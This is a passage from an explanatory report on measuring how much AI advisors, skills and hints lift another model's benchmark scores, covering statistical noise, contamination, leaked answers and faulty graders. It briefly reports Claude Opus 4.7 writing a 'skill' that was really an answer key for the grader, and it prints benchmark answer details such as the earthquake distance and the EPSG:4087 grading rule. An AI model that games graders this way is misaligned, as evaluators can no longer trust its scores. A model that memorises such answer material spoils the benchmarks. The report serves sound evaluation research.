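Repeated runs of one task also form a cluster, so three runs on each of 200 tasks are not 600 independent results. The software library *evalci* (2026), which is for comparing models, has a function to correct for treating them as independent. One solution is to average the runs within each task before calculating the standard error. Another is to resample whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several paraphrases of each question and draws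 whole questions at random, with all their paraphrases, to see how much the result varies.

### How many tasks are enough

An experimenter can estimate the necessary number of tasks before running any. The calculation needs a *significance level*, the accepted risk of reporting an effect when there is none, and the *power*, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Common choices are 5% and 80%. With one run per arm, Miller's formula becomes:

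n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. V is the variance of the difference between the arms, and δ is the smallest uplift the experimenter wants to detect.

Suppose that δ is 3 points and that 15% of tasks change verdict between the arms, 9% for the better and 6% for the worse. By the shortcut above, V is 0.15 − 0.03², or about 0.149. The experiment needs 7.85 × 0.149 / 0.0009, which is about 1,300 tasks. If the share of changed verdicts stays at 15%, detecting an uplift of 5 points takes about 460 tasks, and detecting one of 10 points takes about 110. With the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the smallest uplift that a single run per arm can reliably detect is about 4.8 points.

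Running each task more than once reduces the number of tasks needed. If two thirds of V came from run-to-run variation, five runs of each task per arm would cut the number of tasks from 1,300 to about 600 but more than double the total number of runs.

The share of tasks that will change verdict is hard to guess, so a small pilot is useful. It should give each task a few runs in both arms, because the formula needs the two kinds of variation separately. *evalci* can also simulate the planned experiment for different amounts of shared difficulty between the arms. Testing several assistants requires a further correction, since one of them may look good by luck. The library adjusts the results for all the comparisons, including unfavorable ones.

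### Shuffling the labels in SkillsBench

A *permutation test* estimates how large an uplift could appear by chance if the help did nothing. If skills make no difference, swapping the labels "with skills" and "without skills" should not matter. A computer shuffles the labels many times and recalculates the uplift each time. If the measured uplift is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, it is unlikely to be due to luck.

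Suppose a model passes two of three runs without skills and one of three with them, an apparent loss of 33 points. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs are labeled "with skills", and in ten of them that group has fewer passes than the other. A comparison like this would therefore show a loss half the time even if skills had no effect.

Zhang and Long applied the test to the 1,421 SkillsBench cells from the previous section. They shuffled the labels within each cell 100,000 times, keeping the number of runs per arm the same, and each time calculated the average uplift for each of 83 tasks across its cells. With 83 tests at the 5% level, about four would look significant by luck alone, so they used a correction that aims to keep false findings to 10% of all findings.

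Skills produced a significant gain on 26 tasks and a significant loss on none. Seventeen tasks had a negative average, but even for the task with the strongest evidence of a loss, luck alone would produce a result at least that extreme about 15% of the time. The lowest average was a loss of 13.6 points on a task that involved scheduling blocks of exams, but it came from only 11 cells, of which three fell, one rose and seven stayed the same.

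Zhang and Long also found that the score fell in 169 cells and rose in 547. If skills had no effect anywhere, random variation between runs would have produced about 328 falls (95% range 302 to 353) and about 333 rises. The number of falls alone is therefore not evidence that skills do harm.

Neither result rules out the possibility that skills harmed some tasks. The figure of 328 is based on the assumption that every skill is useless, but most were not. A good skill prevents many of the losses that luck would otherwise cause, so many good skills and a few harmful ones could easily produce fewer than 328 losses.

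The tests for single tasks would also miss all but the largest harms. Zhang and Long estimate that with three runs per arm and 18 combinations of model and harness, the standard error for one task is about 10 points. A skill would have to lower the pass rate by about 24 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time, or by about 13 points with ten runs per arm. This experiment would probably miss a skill that lowers the pass rate on a task by 10 points, which could do real damage in daily use.

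Averaging over models can also hide harm. On a task of grouping images of clouds on Mars, the score rose by an average of 38.1 points in the earlier batch of runs and fell by 28.2 points in the later one, although the skill files were identical. The batches used different models and harnesses, so the skill may have helped some and hurt others. The difference could also be due to luck, since the averages came from only 7 and 13 cells.

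Failing to find a loss is not enough to show that help is harmless. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses *equivalence tests*, in which researchers decide in advance how large a difference would matter. For uplift, an experimenter could set the largest acceptable loss at 3 points and call the help harmless only if the confidence interval excludes any larger loss. The standard error for a single SkillsBench task is near 10 points, so ruling out a loss of more than 3 points would take far more runs.

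### Regression to the mean

A result that stands out is often partly luck, so the next measurement tends to be closer to the average. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Zhang and Long demonstrated it with 1,202 cells that had at least two runs per arm. They set aside one run from each arm, selected cells using the other runs, and then looked at the runs they had set aside.

Among cells with an unassisted score of at least 80%, skills seemed to lower the score by 16.1 points. In the held-out runs, the change was −0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −4.0 to +3.1. Many of these cells had qualified because their unassisted runs were lucky, so skills looked harmful against an unusually good baseline.

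This error can make a useless rule look valuable. In the previous section, loading skills only where the unassisted score was below 80% seemed to beat always loading them. Zhang and Long also tested more complex rules, which used a machine-learning model to predict a skill's effect from 17 features, such as the unassisted score and the size of the skill folder. The table shows each rule's gain, in points, over always loading skills.

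| Rule | Scored on the same runs | Same runs, labels shuffled | Scored on held-out runs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load if the unassisted score is below 80% | +2.9 | +4.5 | +0.1 (−0.7 to +0.9) |
| Load if the predicted gain is large enough | +3.0 | +6.5 | 0.0 (−0.9 to +0.9) |
| Load if a gain is likely and the risk of loss is low | +2.1 | +5.7 | −0.3 (−1.3 to +0.7) |
| Choose whichever arm scored higher | +5.2 | +9.7 | −1.6 (−3.0 to −0.2) |

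The first three rules seemed to gain 2 to 3 points, but the apparent gains grew to between 4 and 7 points when the labels were shuffled. This is probably because leaving out a skill does no harm when skills are useless, while in the real data it often meant losing a benefit. None of the rules showed a significant gain on the held-out runs, and choosing the higher-scoring arm did significantly worse than always loading skills.

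The cautious rule in the third row also appeared to avoid 85% of the losing cells, but with shuffled labels, where every loss was due to chance, it appeared to avoid 94%. A rule of this kind might still work if a developer measured the unassisted score in separate runs and tested the rule on new ones. The held-out intervals are consistent with a small benefit, but not with the 2 to 3 points that the first three rules appeared to gain.

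Looking only at cells where the score fell can also exaggerate how much of the harm from skills comes from timeouts. A timeout usually lowers the score, so this selection favors cells where runs with skills happened to time out. In the later batch, runs with skills timed out 1.26 times as often as runs without them across all cells, but 2.3 times as often in cells where the score fell.

### Harm rates from single attempts

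Chance inflates a harm rate based on single attempts, as in the earlier 200-task example. Bjarnason and colleagues provide a way to estimate the size of this effect. DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once, but only 15.5% every time, so the result varied between attempts on more than a third of the tasks.

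These figures and the spread of the ten scores imply that two identical runs would disagree on roughly 20% of tasks, half in each direction. If an experimenter labelled one of those runs "assisted", its harm rate would be about 10% even though it received no help. For Devstral-2, a stronger model with more consistent results, a similar estimate gives about 6%. The 7.5% harm rate in the 200-task example could therefore be due to chance, even though the 10-point uplift in the same table is significant. The harm rates from MetaKernelBench need the same caution because they also rest on single attempts.

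The simplest check is to run the unassisted arm twice and compare the two runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a *null test*, using two samples from the same model. If the second unassisted run "harms" 7% of tasks, a harm rate of 8% for an assistant is weak evidence of damage. Subtracting 7% from 8% does not give the true harm rate, because good help also prevents some of the chance losses.

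To find out which tasks an assistant really harms, the experimenter has to test the suspected ones in new runs. In Zhang and Long's study, scores in cells that had shown a loss fell by an average of 56.2 points in the runs used to select them, but by only 9.9 points in the held-out runs (95% interval 2.7 to 16.8). Some skills may therefore have hurt some models on some tasks, although a technical fault that affected several runs in the same arm could also explain the remaining loss.

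## How do leaked answers and contaminated tasks distort the uplift?

More runs and tasks reduce random error, but they do not correct for a model that already knew the answers. *Contamination* means that a model saw the test tasks or their solutions during training. *Leakage* means that the help or the experimental set-up reveals something it should not, such as an answer, a grading rule or material from the other arm. Both can make the measured uplift too large or too small.

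### Which model has seen the tasks

Suppose a reference model passes 40% of new tasks alone and 55% with an assistant's plans, an uplift of 15 points. An experimenter tests the pair on 100 tasks without knowing that one or both models saw some of the solutions in training. For simplicity, assume the assistant includes every solution it remembers in its plans, and the reference model passes every task whose solution it remembers or is given.

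| Who remembers solutions | Passed alone | Passed with help | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| Only the reference model, for 20 tasks | 52 | 64 | +12 |
| Only the assistant, for 20 tasks | 40 | 64 | +24 |
| Both models, for the same 20 tasks | 52 | 64 | +12 |
| Both models, for 20 different tasks each | 52 | 73 | +21 |

If the reference model remembers the solutions to 20 tasks, it passes them with or without help, so the measured uplift shrinks. If only the assistant remembers them, the reference model passes 8 of the 20 alone and all 20 with help. Nine of the 24 points of uplift then come from the assistant's memory and would disappear on new tasks. If both models remember solutions, the result depends on how much the remembered tasks overlap.

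Real memorization is patchier than this. A reference model might recall a solution only when the prompt contains a cue, such as a function name from the assistant's plan. The uplift could then grow even though the contamination is in the reference model.

### Contamination and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents both problems in the benchmark that Thangarajah and colleagues used to test repair plans. The benchmark's bug reports and fixes are public, so they can easily end up in training data.

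To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the official fix and could change its approach over 15 turns, while a judge model recorded how much the tested model revealed. For the clearest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. OpenAI published examples but no count of the affected tasks, so the effect on scores is unknown. Brand and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, also rate the benchmark's contamination risk as high.

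This makes the 15-point uplift from Claude Sonnet 4.5's plans harder to interpret. If Sonnet remembered some of the fixes, it could have passed them on in its plans, and the figure would overstate how much the plans help on new bugs. The figure could understate that help if Qwen3-Coder-30B remembered some of the fixes. OpenAI tested neither model, and the two pass rates don't show whether either one remembered fixes.

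OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix did not need, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit covered only tasks that were difficult for a strong model, but the benchmark has only 500 tasks in total. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about its own runs of the benchmark, is now labeled "Flawed".

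Faulty tests usually shrink the uplift. If a test rejects every reasonable solution, the reference model fails with and without help. If the uplift is 15 points on sound tasks and 30% of the tasks in a set are impossible, the measured uplift would be 10.5 points.

An assistant that has seen the tasks can reverse this effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task depended on a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it knew of the parameter from the software's release history. As an assistant, such a model could advise the reference model to add `edit_only`. The advice would look like an ordinary design suggestion but could turn a near-certain failure into a pass.

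### When help becomes leakage

Help can contain a general method, a hint for one task, the answer, or a grading rule that isn't in the task instructions. In one SkillsBench task, an agent must find an earthquake and calculate its distance from the nearest plate boundary. The table gives an invented example of each kind of help for this task.

| Content of the help | Example | What a gain would show |
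|---|---|---|
| General method | Convert coordinates to a suitable map projection before measuring distances | The reference model can use the method, perhaps on other tasks too |
| Hint for this task | Check the boundary to the west of the earthquake | The assistant understood something about this task |
| Answer | The distance is 3,878.27 km | The assistant knew the answer and the reference model copied it |
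| Unstated grading rule | Use the projection with the code EPSG:4087 | The reference model lacked a requirement that the prompt should have stated |

What counts as leakage depends on what the experimenter wants to find out. If the assistant works out the answer and passes it on, that invalidates a test of whether it can teach a method, but it isn't a problem for a developer who only wants correct results. An answer the assistant remembers from training is misleading in both cases, because the assistant won't have memorized answers to new tasks.

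Telling a model about a grading rule is useful help if the rule also applies outside the benchmark. For example, a company's assistant might pass on that the accounts department rejects invoices without an order number. Knowing a rule that exists only in a benchmark's hidden tests has no value outside the benchmark.

In SkillsBench, the clearest success of self-written skills is doubtful because the skill contained answers to the task. The task was to repair a web page whose elements moved around as it loaded. Claude Opus 4.7 passed with its own skill and failed with the curated one. Li and colleagues found that the model had written its skill while it had access to the task's files. The skill named the faulty components, listed every element label that the grader checks, and gave an order for the repairs. It was an excellent plan for repairing this one page, but it was an answer key rather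 than a reusable skill.

### How often model-written hints reveal the answer

*AI Assistants Overassist* measured how much of the solution teachers gave away. The teachers were four models and, for comparison, 25 people. Each teacher watched a student's reasoning appear 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once with a message. The experimenters sorted the messages about 30 brain teasers by how much they revealed.

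| Content of the message | Model teachers | Human teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Answer without a full explanation | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Near-solution | 45.1% | 29.7% |
| Key idea behind the solution | 31.0% | 27.0% |
| Smaller hints and other messages | 4.5% | 32.4% |

About one in five of the models' messages therefore contained the answer, and nearly two thirds contained the answer or something close to it.

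The experiment also included an indirect test for leaked answers, in which the student had to answer immediately after the message, without further reasoning. On brain teasers, the messages raised accuracy by 27 points under this restriction and by 30 without it. On code debugging, the gain was larger under the restriction, 24 points compared with 17. One explanation is that the student could read the solution off the message, though on code the extra reasoning may also have led it to wrong answers. In mathematics, the gain was smaller under the restriction, so the messages there probably left some of the reasoning to the student.

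The messages also didn't reliably help the student with related problems, which they should have done if they taught a method. When the student's prompt included the earlier assisted attempt, its accuracy on a new problem changed by −2 points in mathematics, −4 in debugging and +4 on brain teasers.

*Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* reports much lower leakage. The experimenters told the tutor models not to reveal the final answer, then searched each hint for that answer word for word. The highest rate was about 8% for a small tutor model and about 2% for the larger one that gave most of the hints. The two papers differed in their tasks, their instructions and what they counted as a leak. A word-for-word search misses a hint that leaves only a trivial last step, and it can wrongly flag a hint that contains the same number for another reason.

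### Missing grading rules in SkillsBench

To prevent leakage, SkillsBench, by Li and colleagues, prohibited skills from containing task-specific file names, constants, expected outputs or exact commands that solve a task. Contributors had to write skills for a class of problems, independently of the benchmark. An automated agent checked each submission for leaked solutions, and human reviewers looked for other shortcuts.

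These checks look for answers, so they can miss a skill that supplies a requirement the prompt leaves out. Zhang and Long compared the prompts, skills, official solutions and graders in the benchmark's source code and found clear evidence of such skills in three tasks.

| Task | Score without skills | Score with skills | Lift (points) | Missing from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake distance | 4.9% | 77.1% | +72.2 | Which map projection to use |
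| Protein data in a spreadsheet | 9.3% | 85.2% | +75.9 | That the file must store calculated results |
| Flood days | 1.6% | 77.8% | +76.2 | What counts as a flood |
| All three | 5.0% | 79.6% | +74.6 | |

In the earthquake task, the grader accepts only distances within 10 metres of the official answer. The skill names the projection used to calculate that answer, but the prompt doesn't mention a projection. Zhang and Long gave the grader three distances for the same earthquake. It rejected the distance over the globe's surface (3,552.98 km) and the distance from a common web-map projection (4,152.56 km), and accepted the distance from EPSG:4087, the projection named in the skill (3,878.27 km).

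This finding also suggests a different explanation for a failure that Li and colleagues describe. An agent without the required projection reported 3,562 km, an error they attributed to a wrong coordinate on the plate boundary. But the agent's answer was within 10 km of the distance over the globe's surface, so the missing projection probably accounts for most of the error, and the agent's method would have failed even with a perfect calculation.

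In the protein task, the prompt requires the agent to write spreadsheet formulas, but the grader reads only their stored results. Some software writes a formula without calculating it, so the grader finds an empty cell. The skill includes an instruction to recalculate before saving. Zhang and Long submitted two workbooks with identical formulas in all 143 formula cells. The one with stored results passed all six tests, and the other passed three.

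For the flood task, they relied on reading the code. The prompt does not define a flood, while the skill gives an official flood level and instructions to compare it with each day's highest reading. The grader checks exact numbers of flood days. Li and colleagues credit the gain to a statistical method in the skill, so the two papers differ on which part of the skill mattered.

The three tasks make up 4% of the cells in the audit but account for about 18% of the total gain. Without them, the average lift in these data falls from 18.7 to 16.1 points.

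The fall of 2.6 points does not measure leakage, because the skills for these tasks also contain genuine guidance. The grader tests show that a requirement missing from the prompt can decide whether an answer passes, but not how many agents would have passed if the prompt had stated it. The average lift over all the cells, including these, would be about 15.4 points if the missing requirements explained the whole gain on the three tasks, and would stay at 18.7 if they explained none of it. Other tasks may have similar gaps. Zhang and Long cleared two other suspected tasks, but they recommend checking two with very large gains that they did not resolve.

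The benchmark's own advice shows how hard it is to separate legitimate help from leaked answers. Li and colleagues recommend that skill writers concentrate on "verifier-facing detail an agent cannot infer", and they include the earthquake and protein tasks among their examples of good practice. Such details help an agent pass, but they also mean that the benchmark partly measures how much information its prompts leave out.

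### Leakage between the arms

The unassisted arm can also receive help by accident. If a share c of its runs has the same help as the assisted arm, and those runs are otherwise typical, then:

measured uplift = (1 − c) × true uplift

With a true uplift of 15 points and help in 10% of the unassisted runs, the measured uplift is 13.5 points.

SkillsBench's maintainers examined the opening prompts of 190 runs in the OpenHands harness. Zhang and Long report that 48 skills built into OpenHands appeared in four of the six runs that should have had no skills, and in 155 of the 184 runs with skills. These were not the curated skills under test, so the formula above does not apply directly. But the "no skills" condition varied between runs, and if the built-in skills helped, they raised the baseline. In the runs with skills, they may have made the curated skills harder to notice, since the curated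 skills made up only 2% to 13% of the list.

Three models ran both in OpenHands and in their own company's harness. Skills added an average of 15.3 points in OpenHands and 20.9 points in the company harnesses. The long list of built-in skills might explain part of this gap, but three models are too few to tell, and one of them also had a higher baseline in OpenHands.

In a separate check of 2,333 runs, the maintainers flagged 58 (2.5%) for unusual loading of skills or for skills leaking into the unassisted arm. Zhang and Long could not match these runs to their own data, so they do not estimate how much leakage affected their results.

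Leakage can also give the assisted arm more help than intended. When Claude Code wrote its own skills, the writing and solving sessions shared the same files. Li and colleagues point out that other files could therefore carry over with the skills. Copying only the finished skill into a new container would prevent this.

### Safeguards and their limits

The most direct safeguard is to screen the help for leaked answers. A search for the exact answer is easy to run but misses reworded ones. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) gives models answers either directly or as an equation, and a search for "42" would not find "6 × 7". The judge model in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) is given the correct answer and flags any mathematically equivalent expression. It is also instructed to accept methods and partial set-ups, so it would let through help that contains a near-solution or reveals an unstated grading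 rule.

The screening rules also have to suit the task. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), hints for word problems may not state the final number, and hints for multiple-choice questions may not name the option letter. Hints for questions about whether a sentence on sport is plausible may not use the words "plausible" or "implausible".

*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses several checks on hints for questions about images. An editing model sent back 8.4% of the first proposed hints for revealing the answer or breaking other rules, and the experimenters dropped the 2.6% that still failed after revision. They then trained a model to write hints and read 100 of them. None revealed the answer, but with a sample that small, the true leakage rate could still be as high as about 3%. They also trained one small model to guess the answer from the options alone and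 another to guess it from the options and the hint. Neither saw the question or the image, so if the second did clearly better, that would suggest the hint points to the answer.

Withholding the solution from the assistant gives it less to leak, though it may still work out the answer or have memorized it. If the assistant can read a project's files, it should not have access to the tests or the official solution. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) instead gives the hint-writing model the correct answer, asks it not to reveal that answer, and has a second model judge whether the hints give too much away. This can make hints more accurate, but few assistants in ordinary use have an answer key, so the measured uplift may be too high.

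Experimenters can reduce contamination of both models by writing tasks after the models' training data end, keeping them unpublished, or both. OpenAI recommends writing tasks privately and protecting public ones with passwords and *canary strings*, unique markers that let developers filter a benchmark out of training data.

New tasks can still have faulty graders. After giving up SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes its later audit of that benchmark's 731 public tasks. Automated checks and a researcher's review marked 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and human reviewers marked 34.1%. Some tests were too strict and others let incomplete repairs pass, so OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

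An easier way to check for contamination is to alter known tasks. The experimenter changes the numbers or the setting so that a remembered answer is wrong, then runs both arms on the original and altered tasks. In the invented example with a contaminated assistant, the uplift would fall from 24 points to about 15. The altered tasks have to be as difficult as the originals, because a change in difficulty could itself change the uplift. A model may also remember the method for a well-known problem, and that method would still work with new numbers. *AI Assistants Overassist* used a model to write its related problems and discarded those that tested the wrong skill or had an incorrect official answer.

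To separate a skill's useful guidance from grading rules missing from the prompt, the experimenter can state all the rules in the prompt for both arms. Zhang and Long published revised prompts for their three tasks but have not yet run agents on them. Suppose agents pass 5% of such tasks with the old prompt and 80% with the skill. If the revised prompt alone raised the pass rate to 60%, and adding the skill still gave 80%, the skill's guidance would be worth 20 points instead of 75. Finding every unstated rule takes work, because comparing the grader's code with the prompt only identifies possible omissions, which someone then has to test.

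Reading transcripts can expose leaks that automatic checks miss, such as GPT-5.2's recollection of `edit_only` or the skill that listed the grader's element labels. The experimenter should read both the assistant's messages and the reference model's work, including in runs that passed. But transcripts are often incomplete. In the study of self-written skills, the published records from Gemini CLI omitted tool outputs, and the sessions where models wrote the skills were missing for two of the three harnesses. Even a full transcript may not show whether an assistant worked out a correct repair or remembered it.

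## How much do advising and judging models add, and is their help used?

*Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) reports an early controlled test in which a larger "teacher" model explained problems to a smaller "student" model. The share of problems the teacher could explain, called the *intervention budget*, varied from 0% to 100%. The student answered those problems using the teacher's explanations, and wrote its own explanations for the rest before answering. The baseline was therefore a form of self-assistance, because the arms differed only in who wrote the explanation.

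On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require combining several facts, Flan-T5-Large answered 58% correctly with its own explanations and 63% with explanations from the larger Flan-T5-XL. LLaMA-7B gained about 8 points when the much larger LLaMA-65B taught it. Human-written explanations helped more. When a smaller model taught a larger one, the larger model's accuracy fell steadily as the smaller one explained more problems. On school mathematics, the teacher passed on only the first step of its explanation, because a full explanation would contain the answer.

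The student did better when the teacher chose which questions to explain. The teacher predicted how confident the student would be in the correct answer with and without an explanation, then explained the questions with the largest predicted rise. The student's accuracy peaked at 71% when the teacher explained 40% of the questions, and fell to 63% when it explained all of them, because some explanations were wrong. But these predictions used the answer key, which a teacher would not normally have. When Flan-T5-XL used its own answers instead, the gain from explaining a fifth of the questions dropped from as much as 7 points to no more than 2. LLaMA-65B, a more accurate teacher, still produced a gain of up to 5 points without the key.

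Saha and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to new questions. LLaMA-65B explained ten example questions, and the explained examples stayed in LLaMA-7B's prompt while it answered other questions without further help. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 55% to 61.6%. Examples with answers but no explanations raised it to 59%, so the explanations accounted for less than half of the gain.

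These students answered one short question at a time and could not decline the help. The advisor systems of 2025 and 2026 work with agents that take many steps, so the timing of advice within a task matters too. In some of these systems, the reference model controls whether the advisor is called. Developers have also begun to train advisors on the results of their advice.

### Advice on request from a stronger model

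In April 2026, Anthropic published results for its advisor tool, which let two cheaper models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, call Claude Opus 4.6 for advice mid-task. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 software problems in nine programming languages, Sonnet scored 2.7 points higher with the advisor than alone, averaged over five trials. Using the advisor also cut Sonnet's cost per task by 11.9%.

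The two setups in this comparison differed in more than the advice. Sonnet alone used adaptive thinking, a setting in which the model adjusts how long it reasons. Sonnet with the advisor had thinking switched off and received a system prompt that Anthropic recommends for coding. Switching off thinking saves tokens, which may explain part of the lower cost. It may also have lowered the assisted score, while the prompt may have raised it. The 2.7-point difference therefore reflects all three changes, and the effect of the advice alone could be larger or smaller.

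Anthropic gives no confidence interval for this result. By the earlier rule of thumb, a single run on 300 tasks has a standard error of up to 2.9 points. Averaging five trials reduces that, but luck could still explain much of a 2.7-point gain.

The comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, is cleaner because thinking was off in both arms and neither used the recommended prompt. Anthropic still reports a higher score and a lower cost for Sonnet with the advisor, averaged over five attempts per task. This suggests that advice can save more than it costs, perhaps by reducing the cheaper model's unproductive work.

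Haiku gained much more from having Opus as its advisor. On BrowseComp, whose 1,266 questions require searching the web for hard-to-find facts, it scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus's advice. Each arm had one attempt per question, with thinking off. The 21.5-point gain is about 15 times the rule-of-thumb standard error, so chance cannot explain it. The published results don't include an equal-computation arm, so they don't show what Haiku would have scored by spending the same money on more searching. Anthropic reports that the pair scored 29% below Sonnet alone but cost 85% less, which could make it a good choice for large volumes of work where some errors are acceptable.

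### Advisors trained on the results of their advice

An advisor doesn't have to be stronger than the reference model if it learns in training what helps that model. *How to Train Your Advisor* trains a small advisor using the score of the model it advises as the reward.

In one test, the reference model, GPT-4.1 mini, calculated a person's tax bill from the official filing instructions. It wrote a draft, an advisor model commented on it, and GPT-4.1 mini revised it. GPT-4.1 mini was right 64.8% of the time alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with a trained one. Training the advisor therefore raised accuracy by 24.8 points, but about half of that gain only undid the harm from untrained advice. The trained advisor's uplift over GPT-4.1 mini alone was 12.0 points.

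The trained advisor then helped a stronger model, GPT-5.2, without further training. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 67.2% to 85.6%, a gain of 18.4 points, which the paper's abstract gives as a relative change of 27.4%. The test set had only 25 tasks, so the gain amounts to between four and five more correct tax bills. A larger test could give a noticeably different figure.

Another advisor was trained on software issues. It sent advice after every five steps and received a higher reward when the reference model resolved an issue in fewer steps. Before training, its advice cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's average from 19.1 steps to 13.7, but the share of resolved issues fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. With the trained advisor, the model again resolved 61.2% and averaged 14.4 steps, so the untrained advisor looks better if only steps are counted.

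With Gemini 3 Pro, the trained advisor reduced the average number of steps from 31.7 to 26.3, or 17%. The abstract reports a 24.6% reduction for this model, but that percentage matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The gains depended on whether the advisor had learned something that the reference model lacked. One test used 100 imaginary users, each with a preferred review length that the prompt did not mention. GPT-4o mini scored 0.62 out of 1 alone and 0.85 with a trained advisor. Listing all 100 preferences in its prompt gave only 0.63, so the advisor also helped by picking out the relevant one. On translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, advice added 12.7 points to GPT-4o mini's score for similarity to the reference translation. It added only 1.6 points for GPT-5, which already translated much better alone. Training the advisor brought no significant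 gain on a set of ordinary mathematics problems.

*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* describes a different way to train an advisor and tests it mainly on a financial research agent belonging to the author's company, Samaya AI. The agent first answered 1,819 training questions under four strategies. A teacher model that could see the answers and their grades then selected the advice that would have helped most. To avoid leaking answers, the teacher chose from a fixed list of general instructions, such as covering every company named in the question. A model with eight billion parameters then learned to produce that advice from the question alone.

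The test used 220 new questions, with one run per arm. Graders checked each answer against a list of required items.

| Agent | Required items satisfied | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 52.9% | $0.93 |
| With advice | 56.6% | $1.14 |
| High-effort setting, without advice | 56.0% | $1.81 |

The high-effort agent is a demanding baseline because it also has improved tools and handles long contexts better. The advised agent cost 37% less and scored 0.6 points higher, a lead that could easily be chance. Its 3.7-point gain over the ordinary agent is more convincing but still needs repeated runs, since a pass/fail test with 220 questions would have a standard error of about 3.4 points. Partial credit usually makes the error somewhat smaller.

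In an online shopping test, a much simpler program could have provided most of the advisor's help. The reference model, Qwen3-4B, had to buy a product that matched an instruction. On 500 tasks, advice raised the share of perfect purchases from 3.8% to 23.2%. Qwen3-4B often failed to choose the right size or colour, although the instruction stated them. Telling it to inspect all the options did not help, but telling it which button to click, such as "x-large", did. A short program can copy such values from the instruction, and those values alone raised the share of perfect purchases to 19.4%. The remaining 3.8 points depended on advice that the advisor had to learn from past results.

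The paper also shows that a theoretical limit on uplift can be too high. On questions that require a database query, Qwen3-4B tried nine strategies. If it had used the strategy that scored best on each question, its accuracy would have risen by 20.1 points. When the experimenters reran each question with its best strategy, the gain was only 11.3 points. Some strategies had scored best by luck, so their scores fell on the rerun, an example of the regression to the mean described earlier. The trained advisor, which predicted a good strategy without seeing any results, added 3.1 points on 1,074 questions.

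### Choosing when to consult

For agents, when advice comes can matter as much as which model gives it. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) kept the two models fixed and varied only the timing of the consultations. Gemini 3 Flash did the work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro advised it at most four times per task. The system could consult the advisor before each step, when progress stalled and just before submitting the result.

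Their own method, ARIA, learns a rule for these moments. It sorts them into 24 situations by how far the work has progressed, whether the last output contained an error and whether the agent has already received advice. During training, it records how often the agent eventually succeeds in each situation with and without consulting, and subtracts a small penalty for each consultation. It then consults only in situations where the average result was better with advice.

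The tests covered 50 software issues, 50 command-line tasks and 40 customer-service tasks, none of which ARIA had trained on. The table gives average pass rates over three runs.

| When the agent consults | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ²-bench Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0% | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| When the coordinating model asks | 29.3% | 30.0% | 87.5% |
| At random moments | 28.0% | 30.7% | 85.8% |
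| At every opportunity, up to four | 34.0% | 35.3% | 87.5% |
| By a fixed rule (start, end and stalls) | 41.3% | 34.7% | 83.3% |
| By ARIA's learned rule | 48.0% | 34.7% | 93.3% |
| Advisor does the work alone | 62.0% | 51.3% | 98.3% |

On the software issues, the same advisor added 10 points when the agent consulted it at random and 30 points under the learned rule, with a similar number of consultations per task (2.5 and 2.8). An experimenter who tested only one schedule could therefore badly misjudge how useful an advisor is.

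Consulting at every opportunity did worse than the learned rule, probably because of the limit of four consultations. Tasks had between five and six opportunities on average, so the agent often had no consultations left for the final check, where ARIA used more than half of its consultations. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the limit to ten, the pass rate rose to 54.7%, and the agent consulted nearly twice as often as ARIA.

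ARIA also had an advantage over the fixed rule because it learned from about 150 training runs on tasks from the same benchmark, and the reported costs exclude those runs. On the more varied command-line tasks, ARIA did no better than the fixed rule. Pass rates varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to about 5 points for ARIA, so small differences in the table mean little. Contamination of SWE-bench Verified could also have inflated the gains on software issues.

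With the learned rule, advice still appears to be worth paying for. A run through the 50 software issues cost $11.48 with Gemini 3 Flash alone (about $1.28 per solved issue), $22.09 with ARIA (about $0.92) and $45.90 with Gemini 3.1 Pro alone (about $1.48).

### Critics that help a weak judge

An assistant can also help a model that judges whether another model's answer is right. The judge is then the reference model. Its accuracy matters for training, because a developer who uses its verdicts as rewards will reinforce any wrong answers it accepts.

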